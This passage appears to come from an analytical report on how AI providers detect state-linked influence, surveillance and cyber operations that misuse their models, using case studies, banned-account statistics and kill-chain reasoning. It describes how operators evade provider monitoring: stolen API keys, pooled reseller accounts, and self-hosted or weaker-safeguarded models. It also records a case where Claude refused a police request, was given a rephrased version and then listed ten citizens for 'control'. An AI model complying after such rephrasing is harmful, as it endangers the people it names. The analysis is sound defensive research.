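| 4 | Mainstream media | "No Bell", a Russian-origin operation that placed articles on African news sites |
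| 5 and 6 | Increasingly wide public exposure | No case before October 2026 in OpenAI's reports |

The rating depends more on the kind of outlet reached than on the number of people. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, while one of the largest Facebook pages in No Bell had about 3,000 followers. OpenAI still put No Bell in the higher category because newspapers and news sites had published its articles, many under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. This is defensible, since readers may trust a newspaper more than an anonymous account. The ratings do not measure whether either campaign changed anybody's mind.

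A low rating can also reflect poor evidence. Anthropic put an operation it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates in Category 3 and said a higher rating would need proof of broad public attention or an effect on policy. The operator had written testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony had reached its intended audience, so the rating is best read as a minimum estimate of the operation's impact.

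### From the model to the radio

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station on 98.9 FM. Anthropic, which calls the operation GTG-04001, began investigating after a tip from outside researchers and connected the operator to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the influence work of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company. According to All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

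The operator gave Claude topics and talking points in favour of Russia and against France. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts, and the operator told it to remove stylistic habits that might show the text was machine-written. To a listener, the result sounded like an ordinary programme from a Central African station. Telegram channels and local news outlets also spread the material.

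A provider can check much less about a radio operation than it could about Fish Food. An investigator can search X for an exact sentence and see its view count, but a broadcast is lost unless somebody records it, and the station has no public count of listeners. Anthropic rated the operation Category 4 because the material aired every day. That rating describes the channel well, but the operators controlled the station from the beginning, so no independent editor had to accept the material before it aired. The report gives no estimate of how many people listened.

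Anthropic did see much of how the station was managed. The operator used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, along with job descriptions and a procedure for dismissal after three warnings. Claude also wrote criteria for scoring employees' articles. The operator did the scoring and asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and continued scoring. These documents show foreign direction more clearly than a script would, because a Central African journalist could write a pro-Russian script out of sincere belief.

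The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic does not report whether anyone was harmed.

### Ten names on a list

A surveillance campaign may have no audience to measure. Anthropic's September report describes a cluster of Chinese accounts, GTG-14021, whose users worked for or alongside local police and state security. Their work concerned "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

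One user appeared to belong to a city's cyber police unit. The unit used Claude Code and a set of reusable instructions to extract material from web pages, query a government surveillance database, and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. It also followed Teacher Li's account, one of the targets in OpenAI's case.

A second user, connected to a police academy, asked Claude to process a weekly stability report. Claude refused at first, but after the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Some were to be stopped from petitioning the authorities, some were to be summoned for a coercive talk, and others were to have their movements and communications closely watched.

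The third user worked for a state security bureau that produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The user asked Claude for the gathering point, route and endpoint of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. The user then wrote a manual of these methods for colleagues and included in it an instruction for Claude to act as an analyst for the Chinese state.

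Under the 2011 model, nearly all of this is reconnaissance. The bureau reads public posts and looks people up in its own government's database. It delivers nothing to the people on the list and exploits no flaw in their devices. The harm begins when an official reads ten names and decides what to do about them. The people on the list may learn of the work only when the police arrive. No company's security team monitors the official's office, and the office's own computer staff would regard the work as authorised if they noticed it.

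The provider may therefore be the only outsider with a record of the decision being prepared. Anthropic could read the guidance with the ten names, and it banned the accounts, but it does not report what happened to the ten people. The police could still act on a list they had already received. A provider can tell the victim of a network intrusion to change a password, but a foreign company would have difficulty warning citizens in China without putting them in more danger.

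The provider sees even less when a state-linked user builds software with its model instead of writing reports. A consultant in Bamako used Claude to build Lakana 360 for Mali's intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, the component that writes the dossiers no longer required a warrant by default. The finished system runs on the service's premises with a local AI model, so Anthropic could see the design but not the searches. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept running.

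### Reports to a superior

The police unit's daily reports, the Bangui operator's staff scores and the Takaichi update are all office paperwork. The 2011 kill chain has no stage for such reports, because an intruder's report to a commander does not pass through the victim's network. Nimmo and Hutchins include a phase for coordination and planning, but their examples are mostly preparations, such as training recruits or listing targets, and they do not mention reports on completed work.

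OpenAI found an operation that used its model mainly for such reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, calls it Dark Clark. The users in Russia mostly wrote to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. A provider that searched only for propaganda could have missed most of their activity.

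The reports described the Social Research Center, which the operators seem to have controlled through a fictitious woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It had real employees in the region, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing they worked for Russians. They wrote much of what the centre published, so a search for AI-generated text would not have exposed the centre.

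The campaign's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of its activity seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes operatives who impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The operators used ChatGPT for some forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that at least some of the false claims spread far enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them. These denials are useful confirmation because they came from outside the operation.

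OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the first operation it had placed that high. It rated a separate Iranian operation in the same disclosure Category 4, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. Its operators placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented journalists' names and also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports. The evidence connected Dark Clark to Politology, the organisation Anthropic had found behind the radio operation, but OpenAI did not make a firm attribution.

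In Fish Food, OpenAI had the exact words of the posts but little idea how they reached the accounts that published them. In Dark Clark, it usually lacked the words but had the operators' own description of the organisation, its methods and its supposed results. Posts show what operators want the public to believe, but when operators report to a superior, they have to explain who did what and why it was worth the money, including work they did by phone or with another company's tools.

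Content can still lead investigators to the organisation behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a supposed expert institute in Israel, a website of copied academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favourably. They had to reconstruct the operation's structure from the outside, whereas an internal report may set out such a structure in a few pages.

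Reports are hard to recognise, though. Millions of people ask a model to tidy up a monthly update, and a propaganda classifier is unlikely to block one that uses words like "outreach" and "engagement". Reports also reach the provider late, when the posts are already public or the police already have the names. They may be most useful against the next campaign, since people who write periodic reports usually have more work planned.

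The writer may also be lying. An operator whose budget depends on results will claim credit for any article that suits the cause, even if the journalist would have written it anyway. Investigators can test the claims against rare details, as OpenAI did with the Takaichi hashtag, and give more weight to failures the operator admits.

Finally, a provider can see a report only if the user submits it to that provider's model. In OpenAI's Chinese case, the company learned about hundreds of operators because one of them preferred ChatGPT for polishing prose. That user described colleagues who relied mainly on locally run models, including for internal documents.

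## What counts of banned accounts show

Case reports can't show how common each stage of an attack is, because companies publish the cases they find most notable. Counts of ordinary banned accounts are a better but imperfect guide. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published such a count for 832 banned accounts, in a study covering March 2025 to March 2026. Only 54 of the accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to others. The figure could be this low even if many of these users got far into a victim's network.

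### How accounts became counts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The team summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account had 16 techniques.

| What users sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
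|---|---|
| Defence evasion (avoiding detection) | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, such as attack tools | 69% |
| Writing malware, a part of developing capabilities | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Gaining higher access rights, or damaging systems | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues concluded that attackers mostly use models to prepare an attack, and much less often to make decisions inside a network they have entered.

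However, an ATT&CK label does not show that an attack took place. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier version of the same data, explains that the counts include both users who had the model write code for a technique and users who had it carry out the technique. Someone who asked for a program that copies files from an infected computer may therefore count under data collection without having infected one. This probably helps explain why more than half of the accounts appear under a late-stage activity like data collection.

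Defence evasion may top the table partly because it makes misuse easier to recognise. A program that copies files could be a backup tool, but a user who wants to hide it from antivirus software looks more suspicious. Anthropic is therefore more likely to ban that user, and the study includes only banned users. The category is also broad. MITRE listed 64 techniques under it, and the team found 32 of them in the data.

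### A risk score from 0 to 100

Guru and colleagues gave each account an additive risk score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). In one of their examples, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The account gets a substantial score because the exploit is dangerous, even though the beginner means no harm. The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

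The average score was 46.8, while the 54 accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4. No other technique was as strong a marker of a high score. But lateral movement is also one of the most heavily weighted techniques in the score, so part of this link comes from how the team built it.

The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The number also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Five years ago, using 16 techniques might have pointed to a well-funded, experienced group.

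The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Nearly all of these accounts were probably rated medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version were rated high or critical, although it describes the rating somewhat differently.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and in principle it could explain the whole increase. Suppose that in both halves, 75% of the accounts would be rated medium or higher if investigators knew everything about them. If investigators found enough evidence to give that rating to 45% of those accounts in the first half and 75% in the second, the measured shares would be about 34% and 56%.

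The mix of techniques also changed. Account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. An analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), interpreted the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers had moved on to more significant uses, though they may also have moved their phishing to another company's model.

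Still, the shift towards live operations is consistent with the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It is probably real, but the study can't show how large it was.

### GTG-1002's ordinary profile

GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that ran Claude Code as an agent, received the maximum score of 100. Yet Guru and colleagues found that it used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors.

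They concluded that orchestration set the group apart, meaning the way its software had the model chain the stages together. Version 18 of ATT&CK had no entry for this. Each entry describes a single kind of action, such as logging in to another machine remotely. The entry is the same whether a person completes the whole sequence in a month or an agent does it in an afternoon.

All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete. The team was mapping activity to existing entries, so behaviour without an entry could not add to the count. Anthropic has discussed this gap with MITRE, and repeating the study with the AI-enabled techniques in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK might record some of what this one missed. GTG-1002's top score is also weak evidence that ARiES works, because Anthropic published the score seven months after it disclosed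 the campaign and may have designed the scoring with that case in mind.

### Users missing from the study

The study includes only users Anthropic caught, and those it missed may behave differently. The team kept only the accounts with enough detail to map and does not say how many it left out. This selection may have inflated the 80% share for Claude Code, since a coding agent usually leaves a fuller record than a chat.

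This selection may have raised or lowered the figure for lateral movement. Live attacks send commands and replies from victims' machines through the model, so they may be easier to recognise and describe than a few questions about malware. But people who can work inside a network may also be better at hiding what they do. If users who sought help with lateral movement were twice as likely as other malicious users to end up in the study, their true share would be about 3.4%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 12%.

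The data also come from only one provider, Anthropic. Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies' models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and concludes that the study probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

The counts are an even weaker guide to state-linked groups. Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts and did not break them down by government link, and GTG-1002 is the only state-sponsored actor they discuss. Verizon found state-affiliated actors in close to 15% of breaches, but there is no reason to expect the same share among people banned from Claude.

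Spies may also need a model less at this stage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's intrusion investigations, describes how UNC5221, a Chinese-linked espionage group, took credentials from the settings of hacked VPN devices and used them to log in and move through the network. This method doesn't require AI, so a group like this could get deep into a network without adding to any provider's count of banned accounts.

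### Three factors behind one percentage

A provider's figure for any stage combines three things. Let *R* be the share of campaigns that reach the stage, *U* the share of those that use the provider's model there, and *D* the share of such uses that the provider detects and describes well enough to count. Then

observed share = *R* × *U* × *D*

*U* corresponds to contact, one of the five conditions for observing a stage, and *D* depends mainly on two others, record and recognition. The formula counts each account as one campaign and leaves out the selection problems above and users who only wrote code.

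With invented values, two very different situations both produce the 6.5% for lateral movement:

0.5 × 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.065

0.2 × 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.065

In the first situation, half of all campaigns reach lateral movement, but most attackers do it without the model. In the second, only a fifth of campaigns get that far, and most of those use the model. In a third, half of campaigns could reach lateral movement and 65% of those could use the model for it, but the provider would detect only 20% of these cases, which also gives 0.065 (0.5 × 0.65 × 0.2). The table shows what each situation would mean for 1,000 campaigns.

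| Situation | Reach lateral movement | Use the model for it | Provider counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, mostly without the model | 500 | 130 | 65 |
| Uncommon, mostly with the model | 200 | 130 | 65 |
| Common, mostly missed by the provider | 500 | 325 | 65 |

The provider sees the same 65 cases in each situation, so lateral movement may be rare in its data without being rare in the world. But perfect detection would raise the count to only 130 in the first situation, compared with 325 in the last. In the first, 370 campaigns move through networks without using the model at that stage.

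A high percentage is more informative than a low one. None of the three factors can be greater than 1, so each must be at least as large as their product. The 69% for developing capabilities means that *R*, *U* and *D* were all at least 69% among these accounts. For lateral movement, each could be anywhere from 6.5% to 100%. Even the 69% describes only banned users, many of whom Anthropic may have banned because they were developing attack tools.

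### What incident responders can measure

Incident-response records can help estimate *R*, because responders reconstruct what an intruder did in a network whether or not AI was involved. Mandiant found that intruders used remote services, an ATT&CK technique for lateral movement, in 30.6% of its cases. Fewer than 12 of Anthropic's 832 accounts, or at most 1.3%, had used Claude for this technique.

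Remote services are tools such as Remote Desktop, which lets a person operate another Windows machine over a network. An intruder with a stolen password can open a session in seconds and has little reason to ask a model for help, so *U* is probably low for this technique, at least when a person runs the attack. But an agent that runs the whole intrusion would use the model for this step too.

Estimates of *R* vary between the security companies that respond to attacks. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases the company handled, found that attackers used Remote Desktop inside the network in 66% of them. Mandiant's figure was 22.1%. The two companies have different clients, and 84% of those in the Sophos data had fewer than 1,000 employees.

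If *R* were 30.6%, *U* × *D* would have to be about 21% to give the observed 6.5%. If *R* were 66%, *U* × *D* would have to be about 10%. Both results are probably too low, because *R* is likely to be smaller for the banned users. Responders investigate break-ins that somebody noticed, while many of the banned users may never have broken into anything. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue similarly warns that finding ransomware in 48% of the breaches does not mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody detects it, and a contributor can supply the details.

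Responders have their own blind spot at the start of an attack. Mandiant recorded capability development in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 69% of Anthropic's accounts. Attackers write their tools on their own machines before responders arrive, so the 0.5% figure doesn't show that they seldom make tools. Likewise, the 6.5% figure for lateral movement doesn't show that attackers seldom move laterally.

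*U* is the hardest of the three to measure. Mandiant recorded attackers obtaining AI capabilities in 0.2% of cases. Sophos verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its year of cases, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. But Sophos notes that proving a model wrote a phishing email is nearly impossible. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that much of the activity takes place on attackers' own infrastructure, which its investigators cannot directly observe. The low counts are therefore poor evidence that attackers seldom use AI.

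To estimate *U*, investigators would need a set of intrusions that responders had fully reconstructed, along with the AI accounts behind them. They could then count how often the intruders used a model at each stage. A provider could estimate *D* by itself. Testers could carry out known attack steps through ordinary-looking accounts, and the provider could then check how many its systems flagged and its summaries described.

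### Phishing in Verizon's breach data

Verizon could compare Anthropic's accounts with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. In the breaches, attackers got in through phishing in only 16% of cases, a share that has barely changed over the past few years. The share in which they exploited software flaws rose from 20% to 31% in one year.

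Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is plausible, but attackers may also be sending many more emails that filters stop, and those would not appear as breaches. Verizon's data exclude fraud against individuals, where AI may have helped more. The rise in exploitation is consistent with attackers using AI for it, but the comparison can't show that AI caused the rise. The two datasets overlap only from March to October 2025, and neither records whether the attackers in a given breach used Claude.

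Verizon also checked whether AI was leading attackers to unusual techniques. For each technique in Anthropic's data, its analysts counted the known malicious programs and attack tools in MITRE's catalogue that use it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none, so most of the AI-assisted work used methods that defenders already know how to detect. As Verizon acknowledges, this check covers only techniques that ATT&CK already lists. It could not have identified GTG-1002's orchestration as unusual. Verizon also warned that AI was progressing so fast that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

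## Activity outside one provider's view

A low count of lateral movement among banned accounts may mean that attackers carried out this step without Claude, using no model, another company's model, or a self-hosted model, which has downloadable weights and runs on their own machines. In all these cases the contact condition fails because nothing reaches the provider. An attacker can also use the provider's model under someone else's identity. The provider then receives the requests but attributes them to the wrong person.

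| How the attacker works | Condition that fails | Who else may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | Contact | The victim or a social media company |
| With another company's model | Contact | That company, or the victim |
| With a self-hosted model | Contact | The victim, but no AI company |
| With the provider's model, through a stolen key or a reseller | Linkage, and often recognition | The owner of the key |

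### Work without a model

Much of state-linked groups' activity does not require AI. OpenAI learned of one example only because the ChatGPT user who reported on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi wanted help with the paperwork. The user also described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographing the posters and circulating the pictures online as if they were authentic.

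In the operation to recruit informants in Syria, the operator used separate systems to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude analysed the messages afterwards, so Anthropic saw them but did not see the extraction. A provider learns of collection done on other systems only if someone later brings the results to its model.

### Several companies' models

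In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the threat actors it banned increasingly appeared to use several AI models. One example was Stop News, a Russian-origin influence operation that came back after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024. Its operators had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a video prompt for each. They then had the script translated into French.

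The images in a finished TikTok video matched the prompts, but OpenAI could not tell which company's model had made them. One caption had a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's French translation, which suggested that the operators had transcribed the caption from the soundtrack. OpenAI could reconstruct this much because the video was public, but the results of an intrusion are seldom public.

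In other cases, a provider sees only that users are interested in another model. The Chinese-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for phishing emails also researched how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. It learned more about the actor behind A2Z, an influence operation it had disrupted in 2024. When Anthropic published an account of an operation on Claude the following year, OpenAI linked that operation to the same actor.

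Users do not always know whose model they are using. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers to train their own models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau, and from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency.

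These people thought they were using Chinese models, but an American company received their data. The forwarded requests are a rare sample of what state-linked users do on services that American providers normally cannot see. The sample is unrepresentative because DeepSeek forwarded requests only from selected users of certain coding tools.

### Models on the attackers' own machines

OpenAI saw Chinese police reports that described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with models the police ran locally. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The claim is plausible because the models are free to download and a police force has good reasons to keep its files off foreign servers.

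Anthropic has firmer evidence from the case of a Chinese defence researcher with links to the Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher used Claude to build software that ranks radar sites and air defences as targets, and at one point changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could follow the software through 12 versions, but it would not see what the local model did with it afterwards. It would also not see later activity on the surveillance platform in Mali, which kept running after Anthropic banned its builder.

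*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Some users of these models still have a provider because they rent access from a hosting company. APT28's malware, for example, used a model through Hugging Face. A group that wants to avoid all outside records has to run the model itself.

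The police user and the defence researcher were both discovered because they also used a monitored service. A group that did everything on its own machines would not appear in either company's reports.

### Stolen keys and resellers

A customer's software sends an API key, a secret string of characters, with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who steals the key can send requests in the customer's name. According to Anthropic, the thief can sell the key, use it to get free computing power, and hide their own activity, which appears to be the customer's.

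In spring 2026 a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and its requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The hacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets and, in one theft, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

When an attacker uses a stolen key, the contact condition holds, and the provider keeps whatever record the key owner's contract allows. Linkage goes wrong because the provider adds the attacker's requests to the innocent owner's history. But the owner can help an investigator identify which requests came from someone else.

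The clearest cases of stolen keys involve criminals and activists, while the evidence on state-linked groups is mostly about disguised accounts. Google describes an emerging ecosystem of relays, pooled accounts and automatic registration services that state-sponsored and criminal groups use to access the best commercial models anonymously. It saw one Chinese-linked group, UNC6201, try to use a tool that opens premium accounts automatically. Another, UNC5673, which mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

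Pooling many customers' requests in shared accounts makes it much harder to link the requests that come from one group. If a group sends 600 requests in a week and a reseller spreads them evenly over 300 accounts, each account contains two of them, mixed with requests from many other customers. A provider that judges accounts one at a time would see almost no evidence of the group's activity, and banning one account would barely affect the group.

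Anthropic tries to trace networks of accounts to the organisation behind them. It banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba had used to copy Claude's abilities, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This was commercial copying, not espionage, but it shows that one account may serve several organisations and that an organisation can keep using a model after losing thousands of accounts.

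Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. An attacker who bought access from this group would have believed that Anthropic could see the requests, but Anthropic received none of them.

### What attackers give up by leaving

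A group that runs its own model avoids a provider's bans and logs but has to use a weaker model. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap for the research group Epoch AI. In October, the best downloadable model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that between January and May the gap in general ability averaged four months.

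The two estimates, both from Epoch AI, use different tests and cover different periods, so they can both be right. The cyber figure matters more for an intruder, while a propagandist who needs fluent text would lose little by using a model that is six months behind. General estimates of the gap may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose contents developers cannot access.

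By mid-2026, a group with its own servers could probably run a model at least as capable as the one used by GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that ran Claude as an agent. AISI tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, two months after it detected GTG-1002. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test does not show how GLM-5.2 would do against a well-protected company.

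In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Attackers who leave a provider's service also escape most refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but outsiders found much the same with the previous version. AISI met little resistance from safeguards in its tests. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The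 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026).

For many intruders, the practical loss is therefore probably smaller than six or seven months. The attackers in Anthropic's September report were already using the company's less capable models. If attackers cannot get useful help from the best model, their loss should be measured from the most capable model that does help them.

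The loss is greater for people without much money, because the largest models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year. A lone hacker with a home computer may be up to a year behind, while a state agency can afford to run a newer model.

### Whether monitoring drives attackers away

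If a downloadable model is good enough, a careful group has little reason to let an American company read its requests. Monitoring would then mostly drive away careful groups, and providers' reports would describe the careless ones that stayed. The security newsletter Risky Business takes a similar view of limits on access in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). It interprets a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that AI's offensive abilities can no longer be reserved for benign users, and it agrees because of the progress of open models.

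There is some evidence that exposure and safeguards change behaviour. The French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, found that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. In a more direct example, Zhipu staff tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic observed that they switched expressly because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker. But they moved from one monitored service to others, and they left because of blocking, not because they feared being watched.

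Other groups have gone to some trouble to keep using commercial models. Stop News returned to ChatGPT for text after its ban. The Chinese defence researcher kept using Claude despite having a local model. UNC5673 pooled accounts with three American companies, which it would not need to do if Chinese models served it equally well. The Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 relied on Claude, although Russian intelligence could presumably afford to run its own model. This is good evidence that some capable groups still think commercial models are worth the risk.

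A group that misuses AI models may be careful about some things and careless about others. Staff at Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which Anthropic blocks in Iran, but then repeatedly named their employers and jobs in conversation with the model. A group may also keep its most secret work on a local model and use a commercial one for the rest.

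None of this shows how many groups leave. Suppose a provider bans 100 state-linked groups and later catches 30 of them with new accounts. The other 70 may have left or returned unnoticed. If the provider catches half of the groups that return, then 60 came back and 40 left, but if it catches only 30%, all 100 came back.

The provider would also have trouble telling whether careful groups were more likely to leave. Suppose 50 of the 100 groups are careful, 50 are careless, and 30 of each return. The provider catches 80% of the careless returners, or 24 groups, and 20% of the careful ones, or 6 groups. In its records, careless groups appear four times as likely to return, even though both kinds returned at the same rate.

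The 100 do not include groups that never opened an account because they expected monitoring. To count those groups, investigators would need evidence from elsewhere, such as an attacker's server with a local model on it.

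## Does stage-by-stage detection carry over to a provider?

The kill-chain argument rests on five premises about attackers and defenders:

1. The attacker must pass through every stage.
2. The defender is in a position to see traces of each stage.
3. Breaking one stage stops the attack.
4. Attackers reuse tools and habits, so old indicators reveal new attempts.
5. Earlier detection leaves more time to act.

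Hutchins and colleagues wrote about a company defending its own network, where all five premises are at least roughly true. For an AI provider, the premise about reuse holds up best and the premise that breaking the chain once stops the attack holds up worst.

### Skipped and overlapping stages

An intruder who wants files from a machine has to gain access to it first, and AI doesn't change that. The Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 automated most of its work but still went from reconnaissance through phishing to theft. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a technical report for the US Department of Defense, states a more general axiom, that any malicious activity has at least two phases, which the attacker must complete in succession. But it also notes that nobody has shown that one set of phases fits every attack.

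The seven stages of the kill chain clearly don't carry over to a provider. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that exploitation matters only if the attacker uses an exploit, and installation only if the attacker uses malware. Somebody who logs in with a stolen password may need neither. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions that Anthropic disrupted began this way. The affiliates searched apps and public code for passwords and access tokens, tested what they found, and used one working login to obtain others. They also created their own logins inside victims' systems to keep access after the victims cancelled the stolen ones, which served the purpose of installation without a backdoor program.

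Agents cause a different problem because they can work on several stages at once. The Changsha group, GTG-10007, routinely had a lead agent divide reconnaissance and the work that follows a break-in among many other agents running in parallel. Its scanning also ran in a loop, with each round using the results of the last.

Suppose the imaginary group that wants turbine designs attacks the manufacturer and two of its suppliers. One agent copies files from the first supplier while another tries passwords at the second. A third finds the manufacturer's server addresses in the copied files and starts scanning them, so reconnaissance of the manufacturer comes after theft from the supplier. The stages still occur in order at each company, but all three agents may be using one account. The provider would then receive their requests mixed together and could not assign the account to a single stage.

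The premise therefore holds only in the sense that, for a given target, some steps have to come before others. A network defender can still use that order to work backwards from a backdoor to the email that delivered it. A provider that sees an agent inside a network can infer that somebody got in, but the group may have bought the password from a criminal, in which case the provider's records contain no earlier stage.

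### Models that allow loops and gaps

Security researchers have proposed several alternatives to the fixed order. According to Tech Monitor, the security company Carbon Black suggested a model in which the attack runs in an endless loop. Pols designed the Unified Kill Chain in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Fancy Bear, also called APT28, is a Russian military intelligence group. Microsoft dates the Unified Kill Chain to 2017 and describes it as an 18-stage combination of the kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK.

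The extra stages let an analyst describe an intrusion in more detail, including what happens after the break-in, but they don't help a provider see more of it. If a group uses the model only to write phishing emails, the provider has evidence of one stage out of 18 instead of one out of seven.

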